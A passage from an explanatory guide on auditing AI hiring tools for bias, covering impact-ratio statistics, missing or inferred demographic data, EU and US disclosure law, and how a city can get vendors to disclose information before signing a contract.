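If half the city's 2,000 applicants were women, a full year of applications would give the result in the middle row. The interval excludes 1, so the auditor could say that the tool selects women less often. But it includes values on both sides of 0.8, so the auditor could not tell whether the ratio is below the four-fifths line. If the estimate is exactly 0.80, more applicants would not help, because the interval would still include values on both sides.

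Judging a ratio takes fewer people when it is further from the 0.80 line. With 1,000 people in each group and a rate of 0.50 for men, an observed ratio of 0.72 has an interval of 0.65 to just under 0.80. For a ratio of 0.75, getting the whole interval below 0.80 would take about 2,460 people in each group, or two and a half years of applications. Those figures pool all the city's jobs. If the ratio of 0.72 for clerical jobs came from 100 men and 100 women, its interval would run from 0.52 to just under 1.

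Smaller groups are even harder to assess. Zaccour and colleagues say that auditors need at least several hundred records for each group, even when the data is otherwise perfect. A group that makes up 5% of the city's applicants would supply 100 records a year.

The city could use several years of records, but the vendor may have changed the tool in that time. The city could also combine its data with that of other employers who use the same tool. New York City allows this in its compulsory audits if the employer contributes its own data or is using the tool for the first time, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. Combining data narrows the interval, but the resulting ratio may not describe any employer's actual hiring. If the extra data isn't comparable,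 the auditor should report the wide interval and say that the question remains open.

### When applicants do not state their group

The formula for the interval assumes that the auditor knows everyone's group. Suppose that the tool assesses the city's 2,000 applicants with these results:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Group B | 600 | 270 | 45% |
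| Unknown | 800 | 360 | 45% |

Leaving out the unknown cases gives a ratio of 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 1.01. Most readers would find that reassuring, but the unknown cases could hide a large disparity in either direction. If all 360 people of unknown group whom the tool selected belonged to group A, and the 440 it did not select belonged to group B, the selection rates would be 660/960 = 69% for A and 270/1,040 = 26% for B, a ratio of 0.38. If the assignments were reversed, group A would be at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.44.

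Neither extreme is likely, but a much smaller imbalance is enough to cross the four-fifths line. Suppose the unknown cases include 400 people from each group. The ratio would drop below 0.8 if the tool had selected 217 (54%) of those in group A and 143 (36%) of those in group B. The groups' selection rates would only have to differ somewhat more among people who didn't answer than among those who did.

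Collecting more applications would not help if the same share of people declined to answer. The auditor needs to get answers from some of the 800, perhaps by following up with a random sample. The auditor should also report the number of unknown cases and the range of possible ratios next to the headline figure. New York City requires employers to publish the number of people in the unknown category, but lets them exclude those people from the ratio.

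### Ways to find out applicants' groups

Auditors and vendors often have no data on the demographic groups people belong to. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had data on gender and age, but few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race. Outside consultants and companies that sell to other businesses generally had very little sensitive data. A vendor that says it cannot test its tool for racial bias may therefore be telling the truth, and the buyer is better placed to get the data.

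#### Asking the applicants

Self-report is the most accurate method for those who answer, and regulators prefer it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited providers of AI hiring tools and found that some were guessing gender and ethnicity from names. The ICO (2024) said it had instructed those providers to collect accurate information from candidates.

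The weakness is that some people won't answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has voluntary answers on race from about 6% of its US members, who may differ from the rest. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of bias right, but struggled to estimate its size. The city can ask every applicant on the application form and promise to keep the answers from recruiters, which should produce a much higher response rate than an optional survey.

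The law sometimes restricts even asking people for demographic data. US rules generally bar lenders from collecting data on race for credit other than mortgages. EU law gives special protection to data on race, but not to data on age or gender. A July 2026 regulation amending the EU's AI Act lets organisations process specially protected data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* confirms that this covers deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers. The safeguards include limits on re-use, strong security and deletion once the organisation has corrected the bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Organisations may use the protected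 data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and the results of Zaccour and colleagues would help them show that synthetic data is inadequate.

#### Inferring race from names and addresses

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census figures: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area. The probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r is

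P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all groups r′. Suppose that half the people with a surname are Black and half White, and that the area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its White people. The method gives a probability of two in three that the person is Black. The auditor can then label the person as Black, or count them as two-thirds Black and one-third White.

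Inferring race can produce large errors. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) applied a version of the method that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It labelled 32% of the Black voters as White (140,072 of 433,825). They then compared average car insurance premiums, which they assigned to voters by postcode, age and gender. The gap between Black and White drivers was 29% larger with inferred race than with stated race, while the gap between Asian and White drivers was 14% smaller.

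Two kinds of error affected the estimated gap for Black drivers in opposite directions. Mislabelling mixes the groups and makes them look more alike, which on its own would have cut the gap by over a third. But the method and insurers both use people's addresses, so the mistakes were related to the premiums, which increased the estimate. An auditor could have the same problem with a hiring tool that uses applicants' locations in any way. Counting people fractionally does not reliably avoid it, because earlier work that Xin and colleagues cite found that those estimates can also err in either direction.

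Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, found that inferring race always understates bias in their setting, most seriously when the sample is small. They assumed that the algorithm responds to people's true race and that inference errors are otherwise unrelated to its decisions, so only the mixing effect remained. They devised a correction that uses the inference method's known error rates, and in simulations, audits with the correction detected bias that uncorrected audits missed.

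The correction requires error rates from a similar population. In Imana and colleagues' sample of North Carolina voters, about half of the people the method labelled Black were not Black. Xin and colleagues used a different version of the method on data from the same state, and the figure was 26%. The city could not safely use either figure for its own applicants.

New York City bars inferred data from the bias audits it requires for hiring tools. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes the inferred data in the tools it audited as too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively. Providers often processed this data without a lawful basis and without the candidate's knowledge. The city might still use inference as a rough check on people who didn't answer, where the law allows, but it shouldn't base its main finding on it.

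#### Using a trusted holder

Another organisation, or a separate team, can keep the group data and do the comparison. The city might send an outside body each applicant's code and score. That body would match the codes and scores with the applicants' answers about race and return only the selection rates, so nobody who runs the hiring process would see an individual's answer.

LinkedIn does this with encryption, so that neither side has to trust the other. One team holds estimates of members' race, and the product team holds the AI system's results. Both encrypt the member numbers, which lets them match records without revealing whose they are. The product team also encrypts its results in a form that the first team can add up and weight by race without reading them, and then decrypts the totals. In a test with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. But Osoba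 and colleagues report that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary system, and both teams belong to the same company. A city with 2,000 applicants would do better with a contract and a reliable outside body.

A trusted holder protects group data but does not improve its quality. LinkedIn still infers most of its group data, and must leave out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. In one test, every group's result was below 80% of the figure for the system's full test data, probably because of such exclusions. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that sharing data with another organisation increases the security risk, and that the organisation under audit may be unable to check the group data for mistakes.

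#### Constructing test cases

An auditor who writes the applications needs no sensitive data about real people, because the auditor decides what each application reveals about the applicant's group. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the first name, and compares the scores. If the vendor allows it, the auditor can submit thousands of pairs, which avoids the problem of small samples. Imana and colleagues use the same logic when they run two job advertisements at the same time and for the same audience. Outside influences affect both advertisements equally, so any difference in who sees them comes from the platform's algorithm.

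These tests measure how the tool responds to the detail the auditor changed, not how it treats the city's real applicants, who differ in many ways at once. A tool could score "Emily" and "Michael" identically and still select fewer women by relying on a proxy such as career breaks. New York City accepts test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The city sets no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for the test data, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

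## What the law already lets buyers and auditors see

As of December 2026, the law gives an ordinary buyer very little information for checking a hiring tool for bias. Regulators and courts can obtain training data, internal records and sometimes source code. The buyer mostly gets a description of the tool, and in the European Union the vendor doesn't have to supply even that until the end of 2027. The city should still find out what it can already demand, so that it can use its bargaining power to get the rest.

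### What the EU's AI Act makes vendors tell buyers

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on vendors of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A system that does only minor or preparatory work can be exempt from the label, but not if it profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

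Every high-risk system must come with instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text of this duty, the instructions must include:

- the system's intended purpose and the accuracy the buyer can expect, with the metrics behind that figure
- foreseeable circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people
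- "when appropriate", what input data the system needs, and relevant information about the training and test data
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the system's logs

The city would most want performance by group, but "when appropriate" lets the vendor decide first whether to report it. Article 13 also doesn't specify a measure, so a vendor could report equal error rates for men and women and leave out unequal selection rates. The city doesn't get a test account, a copy of the tests behind the figures or a right to check them.

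The vendor must also compile a much fuller file, the technical documentation described in Annex IV. It covers the main design choices, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how people labelled it, and the vendor's signed test reports, including its measures of potentially discriminatory effects. An auditor looking for the cause of a disparity would want this file more than anything else the Act requires. But the vendor writes it for national authorities and the bodies that certify some systems, not for buyers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that arrangement and let more small and mid-sized vendors use a simplified form. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside certification. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself, and perhaps nobody else will read the file unless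 an authority asks for it.

A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be able to answer every question. Article 25 therefore requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor will get. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Since the July amendments, a breach can lead to a fine. The agreement helps the vendor comply with the Act but gives the city no rights.

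Article 25 can give the city more access. A buyer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the vendor's legal duties, according to an unofficial copy of *Article 25*. So does a buyer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The original vendor must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This would be a poor way to get an audit, because the city would have to meet every duty of a vendor.

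### When the high-risk duties begin

Under the official amendments, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. Before the amendments, the date for hiring tools was 2 August 2026. Secondary sources disagree about when the duties apply.

If a vendor put a system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the vendor first sold that type and model, not when a particular customer bought it. A private employer could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that had not changed since 2026 and have no right to the Article 13 information.

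Vendors and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. If the city were in the EU and bought an existing tool today, it might have to wait more than three and a half years for the vendor to comply.

The rule on using sensitive data to detect bias already applies. An organisation that relies on it to process data on race may not transmit that data to "other parties" or let them access it, so using an outside body to match scores with applicants' race is risky. The city could argue that a contractor acting on its instructions is not another party, since EU privacy law distinguishes such contractors from third parties, but the amendments do not define "other parties". It would be safer for the auditor to write the analysis code and for authorised city staff to run it.

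### What regulators can obtain

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives them full access to the vendor's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention model weights.

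These powers have formally applied since August 2026. But the EU postponed the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, so an authority probably cannot use Article 74 on a hiring tool before December 2027.

In July the European Union also gave stronger powers to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A hiring vendor that builds on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead. The Office can order access to a system, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

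Bodies that enforce equality law can also get documentation by asking the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the vendor if necessary. This could well be the most direct official route to evidence of discrimination.

The buyer sees almost none of it. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. This duty began in August 2025, according to the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, although the site lists August 2026. The city could complain to an authority about a vendor, but it is unlikely to get a copy of the file. It could still read the main content of any infringement decision by the AI Office, because the Office must publish it.

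In the United States, the EEOC can subpoena evidence relevant to a charge of discrimination. That power now helps applicants who complain of disparate impact less than it did, because the agency moved in 2025 to close such charges.

### Audit rights under EU privacy and finance law

Two other EU laws are already in force and require a contract to contain audit rights. Neither mentions AI.

The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If the vendor handles applicants' data on the city's behalf, Article 28(3)(h) requires the contract to let the city, or an auditor it appoints, audit and inspect the vendor. The vendor must cooperate and supply the information needed to show that it meets its duties under Article 28, which cover following the city's instructions, security, subcontractors and the deletion of data. An auditor could use this right to find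 out which company's model reads the CVs, or whether the vendor keeps applicants' data for purposes the city never approved. The right does not clearly cover testing whether the tool ranks women lower.

Another part of Article 28 may help more. It requires the vendor to assist the city with its data protection impact assessment, which covers risks to people's rights, including discrimination. The city can therefore ask for information about bias, though the vendor only has to provide what is available to it. Article 28 applies only to the processing the vendor does on the city's behalf. If the vendor trains its own product on applicants' data for its own purposes, it is legally responsible for that use itself, and the city's audit right does not cover it.

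The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other EU financial firms since January 2025, goes much further. Where a technology service supports a "critical or important" function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the vendor. Other contract terms may not obstruct those rights, though the parties can agree on another form of assurance where an audit would affect the vendor's other customers. A bank could probably use Article 30 to audit a model that decides on loans, but not a tool that ranks its job applicants, because losing that tool would hardly endanger the bank. Still, DORA shows that large technology vendors can accept broad audit rights when their customers cannot legally waive them.

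The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision, including applicants, demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. Each explanation covers only the decision about that person, so this is a slow way to learn about a whole ranking system, and the right may not apply where a recruiter genuinely makes the choice.

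### US disclosure rules

Colorado comes closest to imposing a general disclosure duty on ordinary US vendors. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

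The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, housing, credit and several other matters, and it expressly treats ranking as a form of influence. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the vendor must give each buyer:

- a statement of intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used for training, as far as the vendor knows them
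- known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the buyer needs for its own notices to applicants
- notice of updates likely to affect the outputs materially

The notice of updates would help an auditor match ranks to versions of the tool. Vendors must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. But the list doesn't include test results, performance by group or a right to audit, and the vendor may protect its trade secrets. The 2024 law would have made vendors describe how they had tested for discrimination, so buyers lost the most useful disclosure before it took effect.

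The human-review provision gives the buyer an argument for more disclosure. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review, which the buyer must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but doesn't need the source code or weights. A buyer can't easily meet that standard if the vendor won't disclose those factors.

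Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so a buyer cannot sue under the new law. Until 2030, a vendor will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The law defines a buyer as a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is uncertain whether that includes a city government. Buyers still have a strong incentive to look closely, because the law voids contract terms that would shift liability for a buyer's own discrimination to the vendor, or for a vendor's to the buyer.

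Two memoranda from the White House budget office set rules for how federal agencies buy AI, but neither binds cities or companies. M-25-22, from April 2025, directs agencies to put terms for continued testing and monitoring into their AI contracts. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies buying large language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more about training and evaluation where the use warrants it. The memorandum addresses political or ideological bias, and the executive order behind it discourages agencies from demanding model weights. A city could borrow M-25-22's approach to monitoring, but M-26-04 would be of little use for checking whether a tool selects fewer women.

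Illinois has the strongest audit requirement, but it applies only to frontier developers. Its Senate Bill 315 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). Those large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, summary).

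California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois audit examines whether the developer complies with the law, which is mainly about catastrophic risks. If the city's vendor built its tool on a frontier model, the city might learn something about that model's developer from the published results. The results would not cover how the tool ranks job applicants, and the vendor would have no obligation to the city under the law.

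### What a court can order a vendor to disclose

In a US lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand evidence from the other before trial, as long as the evidence is relevant, proportionate and not privileged. A subpoena can reach companies that are not part of the case. If rejected applicants sued the city, both they and the city could therefore seek records from the vendor. Trade secrecy is rarely a complete defence, since a judge can require disclosure under a protective order.

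*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how this works for hiring software. Derek Mobley and other applicants were turned down by employers that used Workday's screening tools, and they are suing Workday rather than the employers. They allege discrimination by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The case began in 2023. In June 2026 the court dismissed part of it and let the rest continue, without a final ruling on whether the tools discriminate.

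In the most important ruling for auditors, on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to give the applicants its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. A court may therefore refuse to make a vendor produce the most direct evidence of whether its system is biased.

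The ruling is one magistrate judge's decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. Privilege protects communications with lawyers and work done for them, not the underlying facts, so it does not cover ordinary records of who applied and whom the tool recommended. An expert could use those records to calculate impact ratios for each job, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the pymetrics data. A vendor that cites its own privileged tests as proof of fairness also risks losing the privilege.

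Discovery can expose buyers as well. *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that Workday had to hand over a list of the companies that use its AI hiring tools. The city should assume that its own name and records could come out the same way. It should not count on litigation to learn about its tool, because the parties in *Mobley* were still arguing over evidence after three years.

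European courts generally offer applicants less. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right under EU equality law to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that an employer's refusal to give any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. If a vendor won't explain its ranking, the employer may therefore find it harder to defend a discrimination claim.

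### The legal risks for uninvited auditors

A journalist or academic who audits a tool without permission has almost no right to information from the vendor. Public records laws may let them ask the city for its contract and results, though these laws usually exempt trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms, which include LinkedIn but not the typical hiring vendor. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the tool from outside and risks breaking three kinds of rules.

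Many websites' terms of service ban fake accounts and automated data collection, both of which an auditor may need. In 2022 a federal court found that the analytics company hiQ Labs had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors create false identities. A company can also close an auditor's account, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform.

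**Computer misuse law.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles, and a federal trial court ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the Act. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use part of a system does not commit this crime merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Getting round a password or another technical barrier is still legally risky.

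**Copyright law.** Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software, but has an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a similar exemption for research into bias and other failures in AI. It recommended against it, largely because it thought other obstacles, such as account bans, were holding researchers back.

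An auditor who submits paired applications through a public form, without bypassing any access controls, now looks unlikely to be prosecuted. A breach-of-contract claim is more plausible, and the cost of defending against one may deter a university or a small newsroom.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and independent reviewers could decide who qualifies. The proposal suits companies whose models anyone can sign up to use. It would do less for hiring tools, because outside researchers often have no account to protect and can reach the tool only through an employer. A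 city could help by publicly permitting tests of its own application form, but it can't waive the vendor's rights.

### Who may see what in December 2026

| Who | What the law gives them | Main limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a high-risk system in the EU | Instructions for use, with accuracy and sometimes performance by group | No test reports and no right to verify | 2 December 2027; older systems later or never, but by 2 August 2030 for public authorities |
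| EU buyer whose vendor handles personal data for it | Audits and inspections of how the vendor handles the data | Does not clearly cover bias | Now |
| EU financial firm | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | Critical or important functions only | Now |
| Buyer in Colorado | Intended uses, training data categories, limitations, notice of updates | No test results; trade secrets protected | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
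| US federal agency | Contract terms for monitoring; basic documents on language models | The agency must write them into the contract | Now |
| EU market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets; source code on two conditions | Must keep them confidential | In practice, 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| Independent auditor under the Illinois law | Access for a yearly compliance audit | Large frontier developers only | 2028 |
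| Party to a US lawsuit | Relevant records that are not privileged | May exclude bias tests run through lawyers | Now, once somebody sues |
| Uninvited auditor | Public information and the results of outside tests | Terms of service, account bans, technical barriers | Now |

New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools are a local exception.

The gap is widest for an ordinary private buyer. A retailer in Ohio that ranks applicants with a vendor's tool has no general right to the vendor's bias tests, a list of the tool's inputs or a test account, even though it may be liable for the results. A retailer in Germany can audit how the vendor handles its applicants' data, and may receive an Article 13 description from December 2027 if the tool is new enough. Both can analyse their own records. Anything else depends on what the vendor agrees to, and the vendor has most reason to agree before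 the buyer signs.

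## Getting disclosure before the contract is signed

Before the city signs, it can still buy from another vendor. After it signs, switching would mean paying for another system, moving its data and retraining its recruiters, so the vendor can refuse a request for disclosure with little risk of losing the city's business. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, say that buyers largely lose the chance to negotiate over transparency and fairness once they sign. In one dataset they used, which covered more than 600 state AI contracts, the average contract ran for seven years.

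*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Several regretted how they had negotiated a contract, because the harm appeared only once the system was in use. One city that struggled to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed five support calls.

A buyer has limited power even before signing, particularly one with only 2,000 applicants a year. Vendors refused to tell some of these cities how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on city data. Employees who could cancel the purchase had the most success. One city's policy made "proprietary" an unacceptable answer to basic questions about performance, and when a vendor gave that answer, the IT director didn't buy. Elsewhere, the staff who reviewed AI had no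 such authority, and many purchases went ahead anyway. Before it talks to any vendor, the city should therefore decide who can stop the purchase.

Buyers often make little use of the period before signing. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness or accountability. That is roughly one transparency provision per contract and fewer than one fairness or accountability provision for every two contracts. A transparency provision might be an audit right or just a duty to send reports. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, had no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent performance audits.

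A buyer that doesn't negotiate gets the vendor's terms. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, showing that 92% of AI vendors claim broad rights to use customers' data and only 17% commit to full regulatory compliance.

### Classifying the risk and writing the tender

Close questioning takes staff time, so the buyer should first decide whether the system needs it. Kim and Kesari report that San José's privacy office approves low-risk systems without further review. For high-risk systems, the office carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a questionnaire before testing begins. Under the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, agencies decide whether to use AI for a task before they assess a vendor.

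An AI system's risk classification depends more on its use than on the product. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it affects who gets work, while an interview scheduler from the same vendor is low-risk. The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI come in a high-risk version and a light version. Wall points out in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that many uses, such as spam filters, need neither.

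*Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria, puts a request for information before the tender. The request lets the city learn with little effort what vendors will disclose before it decides what to insist on. In the tender, the city should separate mandatory conditions from scored questions and keep the conditions few, because too many could leave it with no bids. Three would probably be enough: a trial on the city's past applications, selection rates from existing customers (or a reason why none exist), and acceptance of an audit clause attached to the tender.

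The city also has to be able to judge vendors' answers. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures and then couldn't tell whether the figures were good. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical experts, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office of 13 federal purchases. It would be worth having a statistician help for a few days before the tender goes out.

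### Questions that ask for evidence

A short list is enough if each question requires a document, a number or a demonstration:

1. What does the tool predict, and from which inputs? Attach the list.
2. Whose model does it use, and what has that company declined to tell you?
3. Which employers, jobs and years did the training data come from?
4. For each type of job, how many men and women did the tool assess last year, and how many did it place above the cut-off? State the cut-off and the version, and attach the counts. Do the same for race and age.
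5. What faults have customers reported in the past year, and what did you change?
6. When did you last update the tool, and how do you tell customers about updates?
7. What can our auditor test or inspect, and under what conditions?

Suppose that one vendor answers question 4 like this:

> Our AI is rigorously tested for bias and is over 90% accurate. An independent firm has audited it and we are SOC 2 certified. Our methods are proprietary.

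And another like this:

> Three city customers used version 4.2 for clerical jobs from January to September 2026. We counted the top 30% as selected. That group included 462 of 1,400 men (33%) and 405 of 1,500 women (27%), so the women's selection rate was 0.82 times the men's. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. We have no reliable figures for race, because only a fifth of applicants answered, and none yet for age. We do not know what causes the gap. The counts are attached.

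The first answer contains nothing the city can check. It omits what the tool is accurate at and what the audit covered, and SOC 2 concerns security. The second answer reports a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 3.5), but it should still get the higher mark for disclosure. The city can weigh the gap separately, but if it penalises vendors for reporting one, they will learn to send answers like the first.

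Even a vague answer can give the city something to follow up on. If a vendor says that human review takes care of bias, the city can ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they change a ranking.

### What the standard documents prove

Vendors often answer by sending a document they already have.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's own account of a model, often with its training, known risks and test scores | How a hiring tool that uses the model treats applicants |
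| GovAI Coalition AI FactSheet | The vendor's own answers to 23 open questions about purpose, training data, performance and other matters | Whether the answers are accurate |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls over security, and sometimes privacy or other areas | Whether the rankings are fair or predict anything |
| ISO 42001 certificate | That the company runs a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles and risk reviews | Whether any particular product works |
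| Vendor-commissioned bias audit | Selection rates for one set of data, usually for one version and period | The city's own jobs, applicants and cut-off, and the cause of any gap |

A model card may come from a different company than the one selling the tool. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), warns that when an agency buys through an intermediary, what it can learn depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

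The FactSheet is the only document in the table with good evidence on how vendors complete it for public buyers. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José founded in 2023. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public bodies for *Disclosure or Marketing*. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for. Twenty-two of the 39 FactSheets gave little or no relevant information about training data; in one, the vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

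These vendors filled in a voluntary form that the coalition often published, and many treated it as marketing. A vendor competing for a contract may well tell the city more, especially in a confidential annex. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and advise the coalition not to certify products based on it alone.

Agencies use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as signs of a well-run company, partly because nothing comparable exists for bias. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns that a security certification reflects a single point in time and may have been limited in scope. Some SOC 2 reports cover a period of months, but the city should still ask for the full report and check that it covers the hiring tool. A certificate can save work on the subject it covers. Wall notes that a vendor could meet a contract term on quality management with certification under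 ISO 9001, a general quality standard.

A commissioned bias audit comes closest to answering the city's question, but the city needs the whole report rather than the summary. The city should check who could edit the findings and whether the auditor analysed each job separately.

### Testing on the buyer's own applications

None of these documents describes the city's own applicants. According to GAO, federal guidance encourages agencies to test systems before awarding a contract, and says independent tests should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data the system will process once deployed.

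The city could use last year's 2,000 applications, if privacy law allows. Each shortlisted vendor first fixes the version and settings of its tool. City staff then run the same applications through every tool, ideally on computers the vendors can't access, and don't share the applicants' sex and race with the vendors. They choose a cut-off that matches how far down the ranking recruiters actually read, and calculate selection rates for each job. Because every tool ranks the same people, differences between the results come from the tools. Staff can also submit some applications twice to see whether the ranks change, and add a few with foreign qualifications or unusual layouts.

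A trial of this size can expose a large disparity, but it can't rule out bias, particularly for jobs with few applicants. It also won't show who would have done the job well. The city should keep the results and the version number so that an auditor can later check whether the live tool behaves the same way.

Getting access may be the hard part. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. A small paid trial with no duty to continue lets a buyer test a system before signing a full contract. Officials on Maven, a US military project that analyses imagery, told GAO they had awarded fairly small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger ones. Many vendors claim broad rights to customers' data, so the trial agreement should bar the vendor from keeping the applications or training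 on them.

### Scoring refusals

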